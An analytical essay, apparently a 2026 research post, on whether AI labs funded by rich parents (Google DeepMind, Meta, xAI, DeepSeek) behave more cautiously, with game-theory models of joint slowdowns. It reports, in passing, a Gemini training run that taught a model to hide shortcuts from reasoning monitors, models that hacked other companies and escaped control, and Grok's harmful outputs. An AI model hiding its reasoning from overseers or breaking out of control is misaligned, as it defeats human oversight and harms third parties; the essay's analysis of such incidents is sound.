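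Alphabet's growth depends more on AI than its present income does. Its revenue rose by $25.2 billion in a year, and $15.6 billion of that, or 62%, came from the cloud business, which is booming mainly because of demand for AI. Share prices depend heavily on expected growth, so AI probably matters more to the value of Alphabet's stock than to its present income.

Unlike a standalone lab, Google also has an older business that AI could damage. Revenue from search and related products grew by 17% in the second quarter, according to Alphabet (2026), but by only 12% in the third. The company's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that search advertising had slowed more than expected because people were using AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine. Google is still experimenting with advertisements in AI Mode. It is moving users from a product that earns a great deal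 to one that may earn less, presumably because they might otherwise go to ChatGPT.

This gives Google a strong reason to keep its chatbots competitive, but a weaker reason to be first with every dangerous capability. Someone searching for a recipe doesn't need a model that can break into computers, so Google could probably hold back its most capable model for several months and still run a good search engine.

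### Being able to wait and wanting to

Google's early chatbots illustrate the difference between financial and competitive pressure. The company announced its LaMDA language model in May 2021 but did not offer it to the public as a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users in March 2023. Google was rich throughout this period, but it stopped waiting when a competitor took the lead.

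Hassabis says the parent company's money gives him some freedom. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that he told an interviewer at Davos that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money through things like advertisements, which OpenAI was testing at the time. But Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby considers this normal in successful founders. The desire to win is also a reason to hurry, regardless of how the lab is funded.

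*Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, gives a more detailed account. Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He says launch schedules are very important at a company, and people want to release a finished model as soon as they can. His team can argue for more time to test it, but only up to a point.

Shah also attributes slow progress on safety to conflicts between a model's many requirements, which have little to do with greed. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speaking many languages to running quickly, and a change that improves one can damage others unpredictably. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah advises outsiders to think of labs as apathetic about safety rather than hostile to it, and to bring them precise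 proposals that won't interfere with other requirements. If he is right, a rich parent company helps less than one might hope, because more money doesn't remove these conflicts.

Being part of Alphabet only partly frees DeepMind from the need to court investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by selling shares. On 28 October, hours before it published disappointing results, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes this as an attempt to pre-empt the results and counter the perception that Google had fallen behind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, then told analysts that the company was "leading at the frontier" again. Alphabet's shares still fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading.

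Google first offered Carbon, which has advanced hacking abilities, to a group of trusted cyber defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Investors may have influenced when Google announced the model, but the company did not release it generally that day.

### Pay, security and regulators

Linch's point about DeepMind employees' Alphabet stock had become much less convincing by October 2026. AI was driving the growth in cloud revenue, the slowdown in search advertising and the huge capital spending, so most of the good and bad news for shareholders came from AI.

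DeepMind employees' financial incentives still differ from those at a standalone lab in two ways. Alphabet's investors worry about overspending on AI as well as falling behind, so employees don't necessarily gain when the company goes faster. Employees can also sell their shares on the stock market, so they don't have to protect a planned share sale like the one put at risk when OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023.

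The evidence on security is thin. Shah believes that many outside evaluators protect information less well than Google does, and gives this as a reason not to promise them access to test results about chemical and biological weapons, which could help an attacker if they leaked. He may well be right, although he works for the company. But if Google tells outsiders less because its security is better, they will find it harder to check the other advantages of having a large parent company.

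The $5.2 billion payment was for a fine that the European Commission imposed in 2018 for breaking competition law. Google paid it eight years later, and it came to about 4% of one quarter's revenue. A large company has more assets for a government to seize, but it can also afford years of litigation and then pay the fine easily. The Future of Life Institute also names Google, alongside OpenAI, among the companies sued by families who allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a suicide. These are allegations, but they suggest that a company with a reputation to protect can face the same accusations as a standalone lab.

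### Who can stop a release

According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years unsuccessfully pressing Google to agree.

An independent DeepMind would soon have needed much more money than Hoffman had pledged. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a loss of $7.66 billion on its central activities, mainly because of AI research. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would last 12 days. DeepMind would have become another standalone lab looking for investors. By staying, it avoided having to look for them but left the final decisions to Google.

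Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, although it had no financial need to. It made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, and removed it from its AI principles in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships. People who think democracies need military AI won't see this as a safety failure, but it was still a public promise. A year after Google dropped it, Anthropic, which had far less money, refused the Pentagon's terms.

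The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Shah whether his team could veto a model. Shah said that its role is advisory, and that if Pichai disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. If Shah sees a serious problem, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she passes it further up and recommends against launching the model.

Dragan was head of safety and now also helps lead post-training for Gemini, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. This gives her more influence than a safety manager would normally have. It also makes the person who takes warnings to senior management partly responsible for finishing the model.

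Shah dislikes the question about a veto because it implies that the safety team and the company are opponents. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. This works well when they want to do the right thing and lack only information, but it gives no protection when they understand the risk and prefer to launch, which is when incentives matter most.

DeepMind does stop some models below the executive level. Before any launch, it tests whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and Shah says it won't release one with bad enough results. It is harder to find anyone below the top executives who can block a release over catastrophic risks. Google has a Responsibility and Safety Council, whose work includes advising on its robotics models. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives'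 agreement, and recommended that Google appoint an executive risk officer.

OpenAI's safety group is also only advisory, since the company's leaders can overrule it. But a committee of OpenAI's board oversees those decisions, and Anthropic's trustees must approve some risk reports. At Google, the chief executive decides, and he runs a company whose main business is something other than developing AI models. He has less need than Sam Altman to launch any particular model, but he probably also has less time to study it.

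### Late reports and frequent releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

Shah argues that Google doesn't have to test every model for dangerous abilities just before release, though he wasn't discussing this case. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm. Because AI improves fairly smoothly, Shah says, the company can set its warning threshold well below these levels and rely on recent tests of an earlier model.

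For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the alarm goes off at 70, and models gain at most 10 points a month. If the last model scored 65 a month ago, the new one can't be above 75. It may have passed the alarm, but it is still well short of danger. Shah thinks this approach is better than forcing every test into the last days before a launch, when everybody is in a hurry.

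The method works only if models improve slowly compared with the size of the safety margin. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The tester's general index of ability had put Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, launched two weeks earlier. This doesn't prove that the margin was too small, because the index doesn't measure danger and a company can train two models months apart but release them close together. Several small releases may also be safer than one big one, since people have time to find the problems. But a month-old test is less reassuring when a better model arrives every two weeks.

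Shah accepts that if a company relies on a model's good behaviour for safety, it has to test that behaviour before release, because the tendency to behave badly depends on details of training and can change a lot between versions.

None of this justifies publishing a report late. Google could have held Gemini 2.5 Pro back for a few weeks or assigned more people to the report. Either would have been a small sacrifice for such a rich company, but Google did neither.

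### The training mistake

Google's reporting was much better in October 2026. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to hide some of what it was doing. It openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

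Google published this account to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Greenblatt had complained in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained models with such penalties, while OpenAI said it did not. Anthropic clarified its position soon afterwards, in its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's account set out its policy and, more usefully, included measurements of what happens when a lab breaks that policy by accident.

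The disclosure is reasonable evidence of honesty about safety, since nobody outside would otherwise have known, and a lab that cared only about its image would probably have kept quiet. Google suffered some embarrassment but didn't lose any lead over its competitors, so the disclosure doesn't help much in predicting whether Google would delay an important model.

### The Paris Call and other promises

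Shah trusts what Google says about safety more than what Anthropic or OpenAI says, because Google is "very paranoid about commitments". The first version of its safety framework did not use the word "commit", and critics called it weak. Shah replies that the framework gave the public a more accurate idea of what the company would do. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, after he spoke, supports his view.

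Google DeepMind has promised little, but the Future of Life Institute says it has still weakened its position on pausing, and asks it to reverse the change. Hassabis has said he would support a pause. No lab has offered to pause first, including Google DeepMind, which could best afford to. According to the institute, the leading labs' offers to pause would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

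Google also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six national leaders and ten companies signed it. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. SaferAI, which simeon_c created, signed too. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

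Signing required almost nothing of a lab, so a careless lab could have signed as easily as a careful one. Mistral signed after coming last in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore deserve very little credit for signing.

Google's absence is harder to interpret. Google may have refused to sign a vague promise because it takes promises seriously, which fits Shah's description of the company, or it may have wanted to keep its freedom to race. Microsoft, a huge company with many other sources of income, did sign, so size doesn't explain the absence. The absence slightly weakens the claim that a large company will be more cooperative with governments, but it is little evidence of how DeepMind tests its models.

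### What remains of the argument of 2024

In 2024, DeepMind's conduct led observers to expect it to do a lot of safety research and promise little. They could also reasonably expect Google to keep its pledge on weapons, which was still in place. The ownership argument led them to expect DeepMind to be more patient than standalone labs, with slower releases and fuller reports.

DeepMind continued its research and disclosed an embarrassing mistake, so its conduct was a fairly good guide apart from the weapons pledge. There is less evidence that Google's wealth made it patient. Google published at least one safety report late, and by autumn 2026 it was releasing models every couple of weeks. OpenAI stopped training twice that year, and Anthropic put off its next training run, although both had much less money. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since OpenAI stopped only after its models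 had escaped its controls, but it doesn't support the idea that a lab with a rich parent will be the first to slow down.

The claim that Google can afford a delay has held up best, even though its free cash flow is negative. The claim about pay is weaker than it was because Alphabet's share price now depends so much on AI. DeepMind doesn't have to raise its own money, but Google still uses DeepMind's models to impress investors. The claim of better security remains plausible but hard to check, and there is little evidence that Google's size makes it more likely to obey regulators.

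Linch was right that a lab like DeepMind has more room to wait, but that does not mean Google will use it. Google faces a threat to its search business, its investors dislike falling behind, and the lab's leader wants to win. Google's wealth would matter most if a government or an agreement between labs required everyone to stop, because Google could comply more easily than its rivals.

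## Meta, xAI and DeepSeek: other money and other strategies

Google is only one company, and the leader of its lab wants to win regardless of how the lab is funded. Three other labs have had money that didn't come from selling AI. Meta pays for its models with advertising, xAI belongs to a company that earns most of its revenue from satellite internet, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. All three scored well below OpenAI and Anthropic in the latest AI Safety Index, so having other income doesn't seem to be enough to make a lab careful.

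### How Meta gains by giving models away

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and let outside developers download the weights. Giving the models away can be good business, even though they are expensive to make.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it can use AI models as tools without having to sell them as OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI charges $10 for a job that takes $2 of computing power, and Meta publishes a model that does the job about as well. Any company with enough chips could then offer the job for $3, and OpenAI would have to cut its price or build a model so much better that customers would still pay $10. Meta would give up little, because it never planned to rely on income from selling models. It would also avoid having to pay a rival a high price for one.

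Free models could make AI safer by keeping prices low. Labs race partly because investors expect the winner to earn a fortune. If prices stay low, the winner earns less, investors supply less money for the next training run, and a lab loses less by waiting. But low prices can also make labs hurry. If customers pay well only for abilities that no free model has, a lab must keep producing new ones, and it has less time to earn back the cost of each.

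So far the strategy doesn't seem to have lowered the stakes much. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, while Meta's rivals earned more revenue by selling access to their models. Chinese labs have since published many strong models too, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast. Free models might cut prices more if they caught up with the best models that companies charge for.

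The harm from releasing a model's weights is easier to predict. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account or fix a weakness that somebody finds. It can do none of this once other people have the weights, and those people can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

### What Meta gives away now

Meta has changed course twice in 2026. In April it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes this as a pivot from its old strategy. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop. It also promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched with closed weights only five days earlier, as Patience noted in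 *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026).

Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October and sells it only through its own services. Within days it also published the weights of Muse Spark Open for free, as it had promised in August. Meta had first released this weaker model about ten weeks earlier. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons.

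Safety could explain why Meta did not publish Muse Wonder's weights. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Anyone with the weights could have tried to remove those safeguards.

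Keeping the model closed was also the profitable choice, because Meta now sells access to developers and subscribers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed too. A careless company with a product to sell would probably have done the same, so the decision is weak evidence that Meta was being careful.

Muse Spark Open is harder to judge. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave it extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and it met the thresholds for release. Meta also advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Someone could therefore misuse it without relying on a cloud company, which might notice and cut off the service.

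The best defence of the release is that it added little to what people could already download. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without that week's two new American models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one, and thinks the American models are still behind. Anyone planning an attack already had better free models. This defence is fair, but any company that publishes weights can use it as long as someone else has published a better model.

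### Zuckerberg's view of safety

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone* and is surprised that AI developers talk so much about doom. On this view, giving people powerful AI is itself a safety measure, because it stops a few companies or governments from controlling everybody else.

Platformer observes that the policies Zuckerberg proposes match Meta's commercial interests. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed.

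Zuckerberg may still be sincere. Belief and profit both give Meta a reason to release models openly, so an outsider can't tell which matters more to the company. But if fear of concentrated power were the stronger motive, one would expect Meta to publish Muse Wonder too, or at least to say when it will.

### Meta's framework and tests

Meta moved up to fourth place in the Index partly because it published a fuller safety framework. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks, and with paying people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

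Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Staff first work out how a model might help cause a catastrophe, and they usually test a version without safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign the model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. After staff have added the protections and assessed the remaining risk, either official can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

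Wang holds the first of these jobs, runs the division that builds the models, and supervises the director. A warning can therefore end with someone who has a strong reason to launch. Patience reports that Meta announced in August an independent board governance structure for model releases. That would help if the board can refuse a release and is willing to.

Meta promises a detailed safety report for each frontier release "in a timely manner". Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said the full report would be available "soon", and the company used the same word three days later for Muse Spark Open. Both models had shorter model cards. The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open, because Meta can't withdraw an open model if the full report reveals a problem.

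Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes testing Muse Spark against thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses. In April, Meta concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose serious risks of loss of control. Four months later, one of Meta's models hacked another company. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) doesn't name the model, so the April finding may well have been right about Muse Spark. But Meta had trouble controlling at least one model within months of adding loss of control to its framework.

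Meta's treatment of critics is a different kind of failure. The company promises in the framework to protect employees who report violations in good faith. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by suppressing dissent and enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Meta could stop enforcing that agreement without delaying a model or losing a customer, so commercial pressure from the AI race is a poor excuse for continuing to enforce it.

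Meta's safety record in 2026 was somewhat better than observers expected from its low grades in 2025. Meta stopped giving away its best models when it tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has only partly returned to that strategy. Anyone who took the "scorched Earth" account of its incentives literally would have expected it to keep giving them away.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk set up xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. It merged with his social network X, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares in June. xAI went from raising its own money to having a parent company with other income, while Musk stayed in charge.

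SpaceX is much less able than Google to support a lab. Its Starlink satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of its revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, but its AI business lost $6.4 billion. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives total revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion, both including xAI. TechYes reports that about $20 billion of capital spending that year went to xAI, which is more than SpaceX's total revenue.

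After the sale and the listing, xAI still depends on investors, who are now SpaceX's shareholders. They bought into a company that was losing money largely because of AI. Two days before trading was expected to start, PitchBook (2026) quoted a description of xAI's finances as "reckless".

Those shareholders have little say in how fast xAI goes. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes at the time of its IPO filing, so he can set xAI's priorities almost alone. He could even pause its training without leaving all the chips idle, since SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. SOC Investment Group complained that the filing omitted Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

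Grok's best-known failures began before the sale to SpaceX, so SpaceX's ownership can't have caused them. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, and xAI apologised. Around the start of 2026, users got it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

But there is no sign yet that the new owner has made xAI more careful. In its 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. xAI's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the institute found no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Without one, the thresholds give the public very little protection. xAI also didn't test whether its models could automate AI research.

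xAI's overall score fell after the sale in February, although the ownership argument implied that the company would improve. Its earlier F for Current Harms was a better guide. However, the institute's evidence ended only four months after the sale, and part of the fall may be due to xAI not answering the survey or to the upheaval among its staff.

### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek once faced less commercial pressure than any other leading lab. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and it belonged to High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. Until 2026, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek had no outside investors to please and could survive without many customers.

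According to SiliconANGLE (2026), DeepSeek rose to prominence in January 2025, when it published the weights of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek could have used its freedom to test carefully and publish full safety reports, but it released powerful models without ever publishing a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute also found that the company had no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

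High-Flyer's money was eventually no longer enough for Liang's plans. In April 2026, DeepSeek was discussing a first outside investment of at least $300 million. By June, it had raised about $7.4 billion, The Decoder reports. Liang put in about two-fifths of it himself, and the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside investors. In July, DeepSeek was looking for more money to expand its computing capacity, according to Fortune (2026). Sacra, citing Crunchbase, lists another $15.9 billion in October.

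DeepSeek had never taken outside money before it raised roughly $23 billion in about five months. Its history supports the argument, made by critics of the labs, that work at the frontier needs vast amounts of capital.

They also argue that investors will demand profit, but Liang is unusually well protected from that pressure. Most investors in the June round had to invest through a partnership he manages, where they have no votes and can't withdraw their money for five years. Liang told them that he puts basic research and the pursuit of human-level AI ahead of short-term profit, and gentic.news adds that he plans to keep building open-source models. He still has a reason to impress investors, because he may want to raise more money from them later.

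The exception is China's state AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. This gives the Chinese government some influence as a shareholder as well as through regulation.

### What Chinese regulation does

Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of their services and register their algorithms. The Future of Life Institute describes a wider system of national laws, local rules, voluntary standards and policy guidance. The institute thinks DeepSeek's rating largely reflects this system and owes little to any leadership on safety by the company. It considers it "complete passivity" to leave everything to the government when the systems are highly advanced.

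Obeying the government has some merit as a safety strategy. A law can bind a lab even when compliance becomes expensive, whereas the leading American labs weakened their voluntary promises to pause. But rules for a chatbot service in China give little protection against someone in another country who downloads the weights and changes the model, so an open-weight lab that relies on such rules leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

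Regulation also can't explain all of DeepSeek's low score, because Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai work under the same national rules and scored almost twice as high. The institute found Z.ai more transparent than the other Chinese companies and credited it with some safety research of its own. Comparing Alibaba Cloud with Z.ai is another small test of the ownership argument. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a huge online retailer and Z.ai's business is mainly AI, yet their scores were almost identical.

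Linch would have expected DeepSeek to be a patient lab, given its finances before 2026. Observers expected little from it on safety because it was silent on the subject, and they were right, at least about what it published. It may do more testing in private than outsiders know.

### Comparing the three labs

| | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Advertising | SpaceX's other businesses and its shareholders | High-Flyer, then also outside investors from 2026 |
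| Controlling person | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk | Liang Wenfeng |
| Strategy | Sell the best model, give away a weaker one | Spend heavily to catch up | Put research first and publish the weights |
| Main safety act | A fuller framework, with tests before release | A framework with weak thresholds | Compliance with Chinese rules |
| Main failure | A model that hacked another company | Sexualised images of children from Grok | No published safety framework |

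These cases show that other income doesn't by itself make a lab careful, but they don't show that it has no effect. Meta might behave worse if it depended on selling models for income, and nobody can observe what it would do in that situation.

The founders' beliefs complicate the comparison. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company because they were worried about AI, and a new company has to find investors and customers. Standalone labs may therefore get better grades than parent-owned labs because worried people founded them, even if Linch is right that dependence on AI revenue makes labs less careful than they would otherwise be.

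A founder's worry about AI isn't enough to ensure good safety conduct either. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but his lab, xAI, has one of the worst records in the Index.

Founder control probably matters more in these three labs than the source of their money. Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang can each overrule nearly everyone at their companies, so extra income mainly gives them more freedom to do what they already wanted. Zuckerberg wants to spread AI widely, and Liang wants to build human-level AI. Neither has made slowing down a priority. A founder who did want to slow down could use that freedom to wait much longer than Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can.

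## Slowing down alone or together

Any frontier lab that wants to slow down has to think about what the other labs will do, even if it is rich and its founder controls it. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue. The payoffs below are invented numbers for how much each lab likes an outcome, counting money, reputation and its own wish to avoid a catastrophe. A's payoff comes first.

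| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs would rather slow down together and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by slowing down. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the labs' position in the summer of 2026.

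A law can change the payoffs. If the government fines a lab 2 points for continuing, then continuing gives A 2 when B slows down and -1 when B continues, so slowing down is better for A in both cases. Any fine above 1 point would be enough here, provided the labs expect the government to collect it.

Verification can make an agreement to slow down stable once the labs trust each other enough to start, whereas a large enough fine works without that trust. Suppose each lab has a probability p of catching the other if it secretly continues. A lab that catches the other cheating starts training again, and both end up with 1. Cheating on an honest partner then gives 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, while keeping the agreement gives 3. Cheating is better only if p is below one third, so even fairly poor inspections would be enough to deter it. But if A expects B to cheat, A still does better by continuing,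 because it gets 1 that way and only p by slowing down.

A bigger prize for winning makes a joint slowdown harder. If continuing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating gives 10 − 9p, and inspectors have to catch more than 78% of cheats. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the size of the winner's advantage reduces the scope for an agreement more than any other factor. The columnist cites Donald Trump's statement "Whoever wins AI, wins" as an example of talking up that advantage.

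Fear of losing control of its own model has the opposite effect on A. Continuing alone may then be worth only 2 to it, and it will slow down as long as it believes B will too. In the Leuven model, a player that is behind and doesn't much fear a catastrophe may sprint while the leader pauses. This ends when the player behind comes to fear the catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. That result is awkward for Amodei, who wants to slow down American labs and also use export controls to hold China back.

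### The conditional promises of June

Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the company expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

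Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. In the game's terms, p is low and the prize is large. They wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead.

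Four days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed, but they didn't say what OpenAI would do to bring about a slowdown. In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

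In a prisoner's dilemma, even a lab that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown will keep racing until it gets one. So we can't infer much about a lab's sincerity when it calls for a slowdown but keeps racing.

Neither company lost anything by making its statement at the time. Quartz reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May and filed confidentially for a share listing the same week it made its statement. Investors had little reason to object to a promise that would take effect only if their company's rivals stopped too.

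### What a promise reveals if every rival must agree

A lab that cares only about profit might sincerely promise to slow down if its rivals do, because a joint slowdown could suit it better than an expensive race.

A lab that wants to race can also promise to slow down if all its rivals do, as long as it expects at least one to refuse. Suppose it has five rivals and gives each an independent 50% chance of agreeing, so that all five agree about 3% of the time. If a joint slowdown would cost the lab $10 billion, the promise has an expected cost of about $300 million, and the goodwill may be worth more than that. A lab that wants to race is therefore about as likely to make the promise as one that doesn't, so the promise is weak evidence of what a lab wants.

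If each rival instead has a 90% chance of agreeing, there is a 59% chance that all five agree, and the same promise has an expected cost of $5.9 billion. A lab that only wanted goodwill would start looking for a way out. Conditional promises therefore become more informative as the condition comes closer to being met, and it would be worth watching which labs stop talking about their promises at that point.

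Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if everybody else does, arguing that some rival would always refuse, so the company would never have to keep it. That is probably right about the near future. But refusing to make even this promise would show that a lab prefers the race.

A lab's efforts to make the condition come true are better evidence than its promise. It can develop ways of checking training runs, publish figures that help its rivals, or support a law that would bind it. Anthropic said it would research verification and organise discussions with other labs, but the draft bill it shared with Congress counts against the company. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model seemed about to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above a billion dollars.

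### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level.

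The signers asked the government for a way to change the incentives, not for any lab to slow down that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 1,095 signatures from three companies, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

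| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind staff | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most signatures, though they should have had the fewest if stock in a standalone lab made employees keep quiet. But both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios, so employees who signed were hardly defying their employers. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI. The count is weak evidence against the argument about pay, and it would have been much stronger if the employees had asked for something their employers opposed.

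The letter is better evidence of what insiders believe about the race. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and the head of safety at Google DeepMind, and they described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The total later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

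Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that the signers had played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately vague and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names. He may be right, but the vague wording means a signature could come from someone who expects a disaster or from someone who just likes having an emergency option.

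### Agreement without a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay with a three-step plan. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed to only one step without waiting for others. The company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to its own risk teams', and publish their conclusions without its editorial control. Slowing down depended on the other labs, on an exemption from US competition law to let them negotiate, and eventually on authoritarian governments.

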